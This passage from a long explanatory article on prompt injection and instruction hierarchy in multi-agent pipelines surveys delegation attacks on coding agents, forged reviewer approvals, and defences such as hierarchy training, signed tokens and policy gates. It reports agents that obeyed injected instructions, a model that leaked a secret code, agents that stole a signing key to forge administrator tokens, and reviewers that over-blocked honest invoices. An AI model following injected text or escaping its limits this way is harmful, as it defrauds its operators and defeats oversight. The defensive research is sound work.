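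That average also covers only a version of the attack in which the harmful code was in a separate file that the subagent tended not to open. When the subagent's system prompt described the harmful behaviour openly, the attack achieved 55 of 117 combinations of objective and configuration. OpenCode achieved all 13 objectives and Claude Code none, with or without review. Text at the system-effective level therefore doesn't control every model, and Claude Code's subagent still judged what the text asked for. (The paper is inconsistent about the hidden version on Claude Code without review, giving 100% in the text and 86.7% in a table. The 80.3% average matches the table.)

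### How much the label explains

The experiment shows that delegation defeats these agents, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because a subagent also starts with a fresh context. In the case where GPT-5.5 refused to start the attacker's server, the main agent had inspected the source code first. The subagent received a short task without that history and said it would run the script directly. It may have complied because the request looked like the user's, because it hadn't seen the evidence of danger, or for both reasons.

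A cleaner test would give two fresh subagents the same words, one as a user message and the other as a tool result, but He and colleagues did not run one. The WhoWins benchmark controlled for wording and order, and it found that a user's line had a much smaller advantage over a tool result than the jump from 0 to 13 objectives would suggest. However, WhoWins tested different models, and the conflicts they faced were harmless.

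The baseline attacks were also at a disadvantage because the researchers took them from earlier papers but designed the delegation attack themselves. They used a less direct version of it for Claude Code, which more often treated explicit requests to delegate as suspicious. Putting as much effort into improving the tool-level attacks might have narrowed the gap.

These doubts matter less for developers than for the theory. Delegation usually introduces the new label and the fresh context together, so the executor would be exposed whichever one is the cause. The doubts still affect the remedy, because correcting only the label might not fully fix the problem.

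Goals and scheduled tasks provide some further evidence that the problem extends beyond subagents. He and colleagues tested goals in Codex and scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and achieved all 13 objectives in each of the four cases.

### Which role each file receives

A harness can also give outside text a high role when it first loads the text, without any delegation. Li and colleagues examined 12 harnesses to find which sources each one loads and under which roles. Language-model agents searched each harness's code for candidate sources. Ordinary software then checked each candidate by planting a random string in it, running the harness and looking for the string in the request to the model. The string's position in the request showed its role, and further launches in the same project and a different one showed how long it lasted and how far it reached.

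The method confirmed 282 sources. Of these, 183 (64.9%) entered in the system role, 60 in the user role, 9 in the assistant role and 30 in the tool role. The 64.9% shows how many sources besides the developer's own prompt can add text to the system role. It isn't the share of outside text that gains system authority, because it counts sources rather than amounts of text, and many of the sources are settings that the user would normally write.

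Many projects include a file of instructions for coding agents, and products differ in the role they give such files. Codex and Claude Code deliver the file as a user message, while Cline, Kimi CLI, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Pi-mono and Qwen Code put it in the system role. He and colleagues report that Gemini CLI places its file at the user level, while Li and colleagues report that it normally goes in the system role, perhaps because they examined different versions. A company that moves its pipeline from one harness to another could therefore change a file's authority without editing the file.

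Li and colleagues then listed 1,761 pairs of sources in which text might move to a higher role, a wider scope or both. With GPT-5.5 as the model, their test text reached the higher source in 1,315 cases, and the agent acted on it in 1,034. The test used harmless instructions, such as running a "hello world" script, so these figures show that the routes exist but do not measure how often a model would follow damaging instructions.

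They recommend that vendors publish a context manifest, a list of every source that a harness loads, with each source's role, scope and loading rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged the findings, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have released versions meant to reduce the risk. A manifest would help the payments company decide which folders its researcher may write to, but it wouldn't show where the account number in a particular order came from.

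### Carrying provenance through a delegation

He and colleagues propose no remedy. The obvious one is to keep a record of origin attached to text as it moves between agents, so that a file's words still count as a file's words when they reach the executor. The difficulty is that a delegated task legitimately mixes text from several sources. The supervisor's order to pay might contain these parts:

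| Part of the order | Source | Level that fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay this month's paper invoice | The employee | User |
| 4,200 euros, to this account | The invoice | Tool |
| Send the payment in euros | The company's standing rules | System-effective |
| The reviewer has approved it | The reviewer's verdict | None of the three |

No single label suits the whole order. If the harness gave the order the highest authority level among its sources, the account number would gain the authority of the company's rules. If it gave the order the lowest, the order would be treated as tool output, and the executor would have no instruction to follow.

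The harness could label each part separately, but it can track the origin only of text that it copies itself. The supervisor model writes a new sentence, and the harness can't reliably trace its words to particular inputs. If the supervisor labels its own sentence, an invoice that caused an error about an approval may also cause an error about where the approval came from.

Existing systems rarely keep such a record from end to end. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in LLM agents, developers often record sources or tool calls but do little to connect these records across agents. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests the complete chain.

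A beta feature for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models partly solves this problem. In the message format that OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes, a subagent sees each message's type, sender and recipient, which gives it a way to distinguish another agent's task from a human user's request. But the sender line identifies only the last sender, so an order that the supervisor took from the invoice would name the supervisor and not the invoice. A signed message would have the same limit. OpenAI also encrypts the content of these messages, so the developer's application can trace which agent wrote to which but can't read the text in transit or add a note about its origin.

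A supervisor can avoid some of the mixing by passing a reference to a text instead of summarizing it. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend that agents pass file paths, because summaries lose source links, qualifiers and open questions first. The slides recommend this for accuracy and cost, but it can also keep the text in its original role. If the supervisor tells the reviewer where to find the invoice, the reviewer opens it and receives its text as a tool result. However, another agent then reads everything the attacker wrote, and the benefit disappears if the supervisor tells the reviewer to do what the file asks.

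Qwen Code handles stored goals similarly. Its harness inserts a reminder that a goal exists, and the agent has to fetch the text with a tool call. Only the user can set a goal, which removes the simplest way for an outsider's text to become one.

Another option is to check a task before it gets a higher role. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check at delegation, when the software can still recognise that an agent chose the task and a user didn't request it. A second check reviews the subagent's actions when it returns its results, but only adds a warning to the results rather than discarding them. The checking model doesn't receive tool results, which protects it from hostile text in them but also prevents it from tracing where information came from. Anthropic acknowledges that the checker can't tell whether an agent found a job number in a query result or made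 it up. The checker would have the same problem with an account number in the payments pipeline.

In He and colleagues' tests, the delegation attack succeeded in 37.1% of attempts with auto mode on and 31.7% with full access. The samples are too small to show that auto mode made the attack more successful, but there is no sign that it helped. This matters for more users now that Anthropic is making auto mode the default on several plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

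Anthropic has also limited what some relayed messages can authorise. Context Studios' *Claude Code 2.1.166* quotes that version's changelog, under which messages from other Claude sessions "no longer carry user authority" and the receiving session refuses permission requests relayed in them. Anthropic's release notes describe a similar fix for scheduled tasks. Claude Code used to treat the text of these tasks as keyboard input, but now treats it as a notification that can't approve a pending action in auto mode. He et al. tested a later version and found that scheduled text still reached the working agent at the user level. The agent may therefore still mistake it for a request from the user.

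## Training and prompting models to keep roles apart

A harness that labels every message correctly still depends on the model to act on the labels. Developers can try to make the model respond more strongly to them by rewording the prompt, training the model on conflicts between roles, or changing how the labels enter its input. All of these methods give labels more influence, so a wrong label also does more harm. He et al. point out that ordinary training data also gives labels more influence, because in most recorded conversations the assistant does what the system prompt says.

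### Better discrimination or more refusals

The easiest change is to the prompt. A developer can spell out the instruction hierarchy in the system prompt, or build a "sandwich" by repeating the important instruction after the untrusted text. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, a warning about tool output raised average compliance by about 13 points. But a model told to be wary may block more attacks only because it blocks more input of every kind.

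Suppose the payments company tries three versions of its reviewer on 100 fraudulent and 100 honest invoices:

| Reviewer | Fraudulent invoices blocked | Honest invoices blocked | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Bias (*c*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Same model, stricter prompt | 93 | 31 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Better model, original prompt | 93 | 7 | 3.0 | 0 |

A test made up only of attacks would score the last two reviewers equally. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, separates them. Let *H* be the share of fraudulent invoices blocked and *F* the share of honest ones blocked. The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Then

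*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well the reviewer tells fraudulent invoices from honest ones. Bias, *c*, measures how readily it blocks invoices, and a lower value means it blocks more. With the stricter prompt, *z*(0.93) is about 1.5 and *z*(0.31) about −0.5, which gives a sensitivity of 2.0 and a bias of −0.5. The reviewer blocked nine more fraudulent invoices and 15 more honest ones, but got no better at telling them apart.

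Real system prompts seem to affect a model's bias towards answering or refusing more than its ability to tell safe requests from harmful ones (its sensitivity). In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models safe and harmful requests under 72 system prompts. The prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification, each at three levels of clarity. Average bias was 0.553 under prompts that put answering first and 0.302 under prompts that put refusal first, and every model had higher bias under the answering-first prompts. The effects on sensitivity were smaller and differed between models.

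Clearer prompts didn't reliably help models tell harmful requests from safe ones either. Average bias was 0.506 with the vaguest prompts and 0.363 with prompts that gave explicit rules for doubtful cases, while average sensitivity barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. A model with those averages would go from refusing 75% of harmful requests and 4.6% of safe ones to refusing 80% and 5.8%.

The study concerns requests that are harmful whoever sends them, so it is only indirect evidence about authority. It also tested the three newest proprietary models on only 28 to 30 requests each. Some of the prompts told models to treat quoted or retrieved text as data, and these raised the share of replies judged to do so from 0.23% to 0.96%. The judge model counted only replies that made the separation explicit, so it would have missed a model that silently ignored an injected instruction.

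### Training on conflicts between roles

Hierarchy training changes which instructions a model is rewarded for following. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. When instructions were compatible, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across roles and trained the model to answer as if it had seen the whole request in one place. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranked one. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as one the model should ignore.

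Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on types of attack left out of the training data. The trained model did much better than one whose system prompt only described the hierarchy. It also refused harmless requests more often on two tests where those requests were built to resemble attacks. A stricter prompt produces the same shift in bias. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working.

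OpenAI's more recent method uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each task in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) pairs a high-ranked instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, with a blank for a lower-ranked message. During training, an attacker model drafts messages for the blank, tests them on the current version of the model, and revises them. Guo and colleagues graded the answers with a short program instead of a judge model because a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. They kept the tasks easy so that failures would reflect trouble following the hierarchy rather than a lack of skill.

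They define correct behaviour by going down the ranks. Let *B*ᵢ₋₁ be the set of responses that the higher roles still allow, and *C*ᵢ the set that the next role asks for:

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

A lower role can therefore only narrow the choice. Taken literally, this rule, like any pure ranking, still allows injected requests that don't conflict with a higher role's instructions. The blanket rule that Wallace and colleagues used for tool results closes this gap, but it would also teach the executor to ignore the reviewer's verdict if the harness delivered it as a tool result.

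The trained version of GPT-5-Mini followed the higher role in 94.1% of cases on average across 16 tests, up from 84.1%. Its score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections, but only from 88% to 91% on a public set, CyberSecEval 2. Its chat quality dropped somewhat, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 71% to 66%.

This study also shows how easily training can produce bias instead of sensitivity, and how judging by robustness alone can lead to choosing the worse model. One family of tasks penalised the model for refusing harmless requests that looked forbidden. When the researchers left that family out, robustness was slightly higher (95.7%), but the score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on the safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

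Defensive prompts help less once a model has had this training. The sandwich made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust and only slightly less capable. Similar additions to the trained version reduced capability more and helped less, and some made it less robust. A company that changes models should therefore retest its defensive wording instead of reusing it unchanged.

Two extensions would matter to a pipeline like the payments company's. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training that penalizes more serious violations more heavily and covers five levels, so a reviewer could have its own level. Many invoices arrive as scans, and *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) notes that earlier hierarchy training and testing covered only text.

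### What fine-tuning can learn instead of roles

Hierarchy training may encourage the attack memorisation that Ye and colleagues describe, because the attacks in most training sets appear only in the lower role. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, using a GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned with data modelled on the 2024 method. They told the model in the system prompt to refuse certain requests, then added a line telling it to ignore that restriction. A model that distinguishes roles should refuse when the user writes the line and comply when the developer writes it.

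| Model | Refusals, line in the user's message | Refusals, line in the system prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before this fine-tuning | 100% | 74% |
| After this fine-tuning | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Fine-tuning had made the model *less* sensitive to roles. The gap nearly disappeared, which is hard to attribute to noise even though the test used only 50 prompts with ten replies to each. The test also used a reconstruction of the training data instead of OpenAI's own.

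Wang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's message could be read either as data or as a request. For example, the system prompt might ask whether a text calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothesis, and the user's message would be a question. The training set contained no attacks, so the model couldn't succeed on attacks by memorising them, but it learned two shortcuts instead.

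The first was the type of task. The model obeyed the kinds of instructions that had appeared in system prompts during training, such as grammar checks, even when they came from the user. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its answers hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised its resistance to one set of prompt-extraction attacks from 33% to 96%.

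The second shortcut was to treat whatever came closest to the start of the input as the privileged instruction. Placing a few harmless sentences before the real instruction, such as one telling the model it is an AI assistant, cut its success against a simple attack from 100% to below 50%. Empty filler had a similar effect, as did changing only the words' position numbers, so distance from the start was enough to cause the drop. (Ye and colleagues found something similar in gpt-oss-20b, where text at the very start looked like a system prompt even without a tag.) Many real system prompts open with several paragraphs of general guidance, so an executor trained this way could fail to follow its approval rule because a company description came before it.

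### A role signal on every token

Wang and colleagues suspect that models rely on shortcuts because the markers between messages are too weak a signal. In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) similarly criticize delimiters, the markers that show where data begins and ends. Only a few tokens carry this information, so it may fade over a long document, and an attacker who learns the markers can copy them.

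Their alternative puts the role into every token. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Wu and colleagues add a second embedding that depends only on the token's source. For token *x*ₘ with source *h*ₘ, the model receives

*v*ₘ = *E*ᵗᵒᵏᵉⁿ[*x*ₘ] + *E*ˢᵉᵍᵐᵉⁿᵗ[*h*ₘ]

where *h*ₘ is 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the user, 2 for outside data and 3 for the model's own output. This adds only four lists of numbers to the model, which learns them during fine-tuning. The ordinary software sets *h*ₘ, so somebody who writes an invoice can't choose it, whatever words or markers they use.

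The researchers compared this design with plain-text headings and with special delimiter tokens. The injected sentences were meant to make Llama 2 13B write "hacked", and the table gives the share of replies that did not contain it.

| Training examples | Place of the injection | Plain-text headings | Special delimiters | Segment embeddings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | End of the data | 50.8% | 50.6% | 66.4% |
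| Ordinary | Beginning and end | 47.1% | 50.7% | 61.1% |
| With attacks included | End of the data | 92.3% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| With attacks included | Beginning and end | 80.5% | 82.9% | 90.3% |

Special delimiters made little difference when the training data contained no attacks. After training on attacks, models with either delimiters or embeddings performed almost perfectly on injections placed where the training attacks had been, but did worse when the placement changed. Even the best model failed on about 24% of the simplest attacks in the new placement.

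Wang and colleagues proposed a smaller change that uses the position numbers a model already has. If the last system token is at position *k*, the first user token normally gets *k* + 1. They gave it *k* + 1 + *d* instead, with a gap *d* of 256 or 512, and fine-tuned the model on the altered numbering. The order of words within each message stays the same.

| Attacks resisted after training on the first data set | Ordinary fine-tuning | Retrained delimiters | Position gap |
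| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt extraction (TensorTrust), Llama | 33% | 35% | 62% |
| Hijacking (TensorTrust), Llama | 33% | 32% | 37% |
| Prompt extraction (TensorTrust), Gemma | 70% | 75% | 92% |
| Hijacking (TensorTrust), Gemma | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap also reduced the second shortcut, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues present it as better than patching the training data, since each patch fixes one shortcut and leaves the next one to find. That worry is reasonable, but on Llama the swapped examples did more against these two kinds of attack (96% and 72%) than the gap did. Developers can combine the two methods, and would probably want to.

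A company that rents a model can't use either design, because adding one requires retraining the weights. Both studies used small, old models. Wu and colleagues tested only single-turn conversations and report limited robustness against attacks adapted to the defence. In principle, their method could give a reviewer its own segment, which the usual chat roles don't allow, but it would still give the supervisor's whole order a single label.

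### Where reasoning models fail

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can show where obedience to the hierarchy breaks down. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, distinguish three stages:

| Stage | Failure | How it might look in the executor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identification | The reasoning omits or misstates a relevant instruction | It never mentions the rule that payments need approval |
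| Resolution | The reasoning finds the instructions but ranks them wrongly | It notes the rule, then lets an urgent order prevail |
| Realisation | The reasoning reaches the right decision but the output departs from it | It concludes that it must wait, then sends the money |

Their definition of a conflict also covers any action outside the scope that higher-ranked sources have authorised, not just a clash between two explicit instructions. A stray request in an invoice to forward the receipt would therefore count.

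Kariyappa and Suh inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between conflicting system and user instructions from the IHEval benchmark. Failures generally became more common as the distance grew. On formatting rules, Qwen3.6 failed mostly at resolution when the distance was short, but as it grew, the model increasingly failed to identify the system instruction at all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on security rules mostly at realisation. In one example, a model noted in its reasoning that the answer must not contain a secret code, then wrote out the system prompt as pseudocode, including the secret code. The exact proportions of each type of failure are uncertain because written traces don't fully record how a model reached its answer and because another model sorted the failures.

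The same models could usually detect a conflict when asked only to look for one. In a small demonstration, the system prompt required English and the user asked for French. Gemma 4 31B followed the system prompt 61.7% of the time after one intervening exchange and never after eight, yet it detected the conflict almost perfectly throughout.

Kariyappa and Suh developed two checks that need no training. An input check runs alongside the main model and looks for a conflict in the model's latest input. If it finds one, the harness discards the answer in progress and starts again with a warning. An output check examines the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if the draft breaks a higher-ranked instruction. The output check reduced failures on formatting rules by 81 to 99% across three models.

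The output check added 48% to the median response time, compared with 17% for the input check. On harmless requests, it raised no false alarms with Gemma or GPT-5.3, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 it wrongly reported a conflict in 13.9% of the formatting cases and 20.8% of the security cases.

The gains shrank when the attacker could adapt. A second model read each reply and rewrote its attack, up to eight times. Against this attacker, the input check reduced successful attacks by 56% on Gemma, by 45% on GPT-5.3 and by less on Claude. The input check had fired in almost all the attacks that still succeeded, so the model received the warning and broke the rule anyway. Russinovich saw the same failure with his AGRI defence. The output check, by contrast, often accepted the bad draft as compliant.

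### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A fixed set of attacks tests a defence only against what the people who wrote the set thought to try. An attacker who knows the defence can keep changing the wording until something works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Milad Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which Guo and colleagues cite, reported that stronger attacks of this kind got past published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks.

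Guo and colleagues tested their own model this way, which few developers of defences do. They hired 127 people, offered them bounties, and let them refine their attacks against the kinds of task used in training.

| Defence | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded | Success per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| With hierarchy training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
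| With hierarchy training and an output check | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The trained model scored perfectly on OpenAI's fixed set of injections, but people still beat it on more than a tenth of these tasks. The researchers also trained a version of GPT-5 without safety guardrails to attack the frozen model, and this attacker's success rate started low and rose during training. The output check slowed the rise.

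Whether newer models resist better depends on the attack. On AgentDojo's own injections, Kariyappa and Suh measured success rates of 3.69% for Gemma 4, 0.53% for GPT-5.3 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6, all without extra defences. These rates are low, but the older models that Chang and colleagues tested on the same benchmark also resisted most plain injections, and did much worse against imitated chat markers. A low success rate for plain injections is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist variations. Similarly, the coding agents that He and colleagues tested resisted most known disguises but not delegation. Newer models seem much harder to fool with published attacks, but apparently nobody has shown the same for attacks designed against them.

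A lower success rate for attacks still helps. If the per-attempt figures carried over to invoices, 1,000 hostile invoices would divert about 15 payments with the untrained model, four with the trained one and two with the output check. Attackers would have to send more invoices for each success, which would take them longer and give the company more chances to notice. The improvement may help even more against ordinary mistakes, where nobody is searching for a weak spot.

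But the averages don't show how the failures are distributed. Once an attacker finds wording that works, they can send it again, and companies that rent the same model may share the weakness. An output check that runs on the same weights, as in both studies, may miss what the main model missed. A lower failure rate also doesn't reduce the loss from a single failure, because the executor can still send whatever the bank's interface allows unless something outside the model limits it.

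## Limits enforced outside the model

The payments company could tell its researcher agent never to send money, or it could not give the agent a bank tool. Text in an invoice might lead the model to attempt a payment either way, but without the tool the attempt fails. A reference monitor is a check outside the model that every protected action must pass through. In a pipeline, it usually sits in the harness or in front of a tool and compares each requested action with a rule written in code. An attacker's wording can't override that rule, but the monitor is limited to the rule and the information available to it.

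### One rule, in a prompt and in code

In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) compared the two kinds of limit using 507 tools for payments, messaging, analytics and other services. Agents reached the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling tools. Each of 200 tasks gave an agent from one department a reason to use another department's tool. In one task, somebody claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue a $5,000 refund.

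| Share of tasks with a forbidden call | All tools visible, no limit stated | All tools visible, permitted ones listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

In the last column, a proxy between the agent and the tools removed forbidden tools from the list it sent to the model. It also checked every call against the same rule, so a model that guessed a hidden tool's name still couldn't use it. The zeros in that column therefore follow from the design. The proxy added about 1.5 milliseconds to a typical tool-list request.

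The models in the first column were not told that any tool was off limits. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) nevertheless describes the 48.5 to 68.5% as the result of prompt-only control. Uppala's abstract encourages this misreading by stating that models chose forbidden tools "even when explicitly instructed not to". The fair comparison is between 4 to 37% with a rule in the prompt and zero with the same rule in code.

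The 4 to 37% range comes from an artificial setting, because Uppala forced the models to call a tool on every task. In a separate test, models could decline 100 requests that their permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With only the prompt to restrain it, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call on 99% of them. Llama, which had the lowest rate of forbidden calls in the main test, made no call on only 13%. The study also used just three small models and one prompt wording. Although the prompt was strict, false claims of rank still got Haiku to make a forbidden call in 22% of the tasks that used them.

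Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, found a similar gap with business rules, such as one that bars an airline's agent from cancelling a flight the customer has already taken. They put the full policy in the system prompt, then ran the same tasks with and without checks in the tools.

| Tasks | Model | Runs that broke a rule, prompt only | Task success, prompt only | Task success, with checks |
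| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline bookings | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline bookings | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, hostile user | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

With the checks on, no run broke any of these rules, because the code that had counted violations now blocked them. More surprisingly, the agents also completed more tasks, although the gains on airline bookings were too small to be statistically reliable. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent learns from the error message which rule it broke and tries something else, instead of finishing the job wrongly.

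Narrow tools reduced rule-breaking even without an added check. When general-purpose web requests replaced the medical agent's specific tools, the share of runs that broke a rule rose from 23% to 39% with ordinary users and from 62% to 78% with hostile ones.

Code could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 requirements that Hong and colleagues examined, nearly always through simple checks. The rest concerned tone, not making things up, following a set procedure in conversation, and common sense, such as deciding whether a customer has explicitly asked for compensation. At a payments company, software could similarly compare two account numbers, but deciding whether an invoice looks odd would still take judgement.

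### Four controls in the payments pipeline

The invoice with the new bank account and the false claim of finance's approval shows what each control can do.

**Scoped tools.** Each agent gets only the tools its role needs. The researcher can open documents but has no access to the bank, so it can't carry out an instruction in the invoice to pay. But the researcher's report can still lead the supervisor to tell the executor, which has the bank tool, to pay. Uppala's proxy has the same gap, and he excludes from its protection cases where an agent delegates to another with broader permissions.

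**Signed, task-bound tokens.** The executor in the original pipeline has only the supervisor's word that the reviewer approved a payment. The harness can replace that word with a code. When the reviewer's own model call returns a yes, the harness computes

*t* = HMAC(*k*, payment number, account, amount, *n*)

HMAC is a standard way to compute a code that nobody can produce without the secret key *k*, and *n* is a number used only once. Before each payment, a gate in front of the bank tool recomputes the code and marks *n* as used. The researcher can't trigger a payment by writing in its report that the reviewer has approved it, because that claim comes with no code. The supervisor can't change the amount after approval, and one approval can't release two payments. The harness should keep the key out of every model's input.

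A token proves only that the reviewer said yes, so it doesn't help when a misleading report has won the reviewer's genuine approval.

**An independent policy check.** The gate can also check the payment against company policy without relying on the verdict. It might require that the supplier is in the company's register, that the account matches the one on file, and that the amount matches an open purchase order. This check stops the fraudulent payment, as long as no agent in the pipeline can edit the register.

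**Information-flow control.** The gate can also base its decisions on where information came from. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL, a 2025 design that splits the work between two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and fixes the order of the tool calls. A quarantined model reads the outside text but can't change that order. At the payments company, the plan would already include the review before any model opened the invoice, so no text in the invoice could remove it.

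The invoice could still supply a false value for one of the planned steps. Ji and colleagues tested this kind of attack in a simulated smart home, where the owner asked CaMeL to give door access to a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. An attacker had added text to the message that substituted another ID. CaMeL ran the correct plan but gave the attacker access. An account number from an invoice could reach the bank tool in the same way unless a separate rule restricted where account numbers may come from.

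Ji and colleagues' own system, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy sets the rules and the agents can't waive them. It labels each tool by what it can affect, how sensitive its actions are and how far anyone can trust its output. As the agents work, it draws a graph with an arrow for every tool call, tool result and message. Its main rule against injected instructions comes to this:

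external tool with unfiltered output → any agents → tool that writes or executes, of moderate or high sensitivity: deny

In an example from the SEAgent paper, a text message contains an instruction for an SMS agent to have the settings agent uninstall Slack. The settings agent has permission to uninstall apps, so a check on its credentials would allow the call. SEAgent blocks the call because of the path that led to it, which stays in the graph even if the harness relabels the text as a user's request.

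SEAgent stopped every attack in Ji and colleagues' tests, but they wrote its rules for the kinds of attack they tested, and it allows any action that no rule covers. The rule above would also block every legitimate payment at the payments company, because all payments there begin with an outside document and end at the bank. The company could have SEAgent ask an employee instead of refusing, but then the employee would have to confirm every invoice.

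A finer rule would let the amount come from the invoice but require the account to come from the register. SEAgent's graph can't support this rule because it records that one agent sent something to another, but not where each part of the message came from. The simplest solution is probably to give the bank tool a typed field that accepts only a supplier number. The tool would then look up the account itself, and the account on the invoice couldn't be passed to it.

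### Replacing the reviewer and forging its approval

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026), Safin, Zisad and colleagues tested tokens and a policy check in a pipeline much like the payments company's. Gemma 4 31B served as the researcher and the reviewer (which they call the validator), while the supervisor and the executor were ordinary software. They had the executor work on a database of 1,000 real email records so they could see what each action changed. They ran 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, three times under each condition.

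They defined two measures. The unsafe action rate looks at the end of the pipeline:

UAR = unsafe tasks executed / all unsafe tasks

The judgment bypass rate looks at the agent under attack:

JBR = *N*_b / *N*_a

Here *N*_a is the number of attacked trials with an unsafe task, and *N*_b is the number of those in which the attack skipped or displaced the reviewer's genuine judgement. An unsafe action rate (UAR) of 0% would not show by itself that a pipeline with a JBR of 100% is relying entirely on the controls after the reviewer.

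In one attack, the researchers replaced the reviewer with a routine that forged approvals without calling any model. They call this memory poisoning, but the experiment begins after the attacker has taken over the reviewer. In the other attack, the researcher agent retrieved a document containing a fabricated approval, a confidence score and a claim about its origin. The reviewer then read the researcher agent's summary without being told the source.

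| Attack | Token and policy check | Unsafe action rate | Judgment bypass rate | Safe tasks blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer replaced | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Reviewer replaced | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

With the reviewer replaced, every unsafe task ran when the controls were off and none ran when they were on. The JBR of 100% is true by definition, since the replacement never reviewed anything. The main policy was a copy of the labels used to grade the trials, which weakens the 0% result for unsafe actions. Safin and colleagues therefore wrote a second policy that listed which resources each action may touch and did not use the labels. It also blocked every unsafe action.

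The same group wrote the tasks and both policies. The second policy judged each task only by its action and the resources involved, and it agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. The set therefore contained no task in which the action and resources were acceptable but a detail made the task harmful. A diverted payment is such a task, because paying a registered supplier is a normal action and only the account number is wrong.

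Safin and colleagues then tested the token and the policy check separately against an attacker who held the signing key. The token alone was no better than having no controls, because the attacker could sign the forged approvals. The policy check alone stopped everything the two had stopped together. This comparison used a single run of 60 tasks and didn't test how well tokens work when the attacker lacks the key. The researchers conclude that a signature "authorizes provenance, not permission".

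Key theft is a realistic worry. Lee and Lee cite OpenAI's report on the July 2026 incident in which, during an evaluation, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Along the way, the agents stole the token-signing key of a server that supplied them with software packages and used it to forge administrator tokens.

The forged approval in a document never got an unsafe task approved, even with the controls off, but it led the reviewer to block about half of the legitimate tasks. The share blocked fell from 59.3% with the controls off to 49.1% with them on. This difference probably means little, because the controls can only stop tasks the reviewer has already approved, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. An attacker who couldn't steal from the payments company this way might still be able to keep it from paying its suppliers.

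To reduce the false alarms, Safin and colleagues added an "observer", an extra call to the same model that removed claims of earlier approval from the researcher's summary. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%. Without these claims, the reviewer also approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks (three of 72), but the controls behind it stopped all three. The earlier JBR of zero was therefore partly a result of overblocking rather than accurate review. The forged approvals were also blatant, and a subtler one might get past the observer and lead the reviewer to approve an unsafe task.

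### Defences in layers

Signing did far better in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a study from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Paul and Nandy tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 attack texts for each, on a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. They counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its intended scope.

| Route of the attack | Prompts only | Signed messages | Filtered messages | Scoped tools | Anomaly detection | All four |
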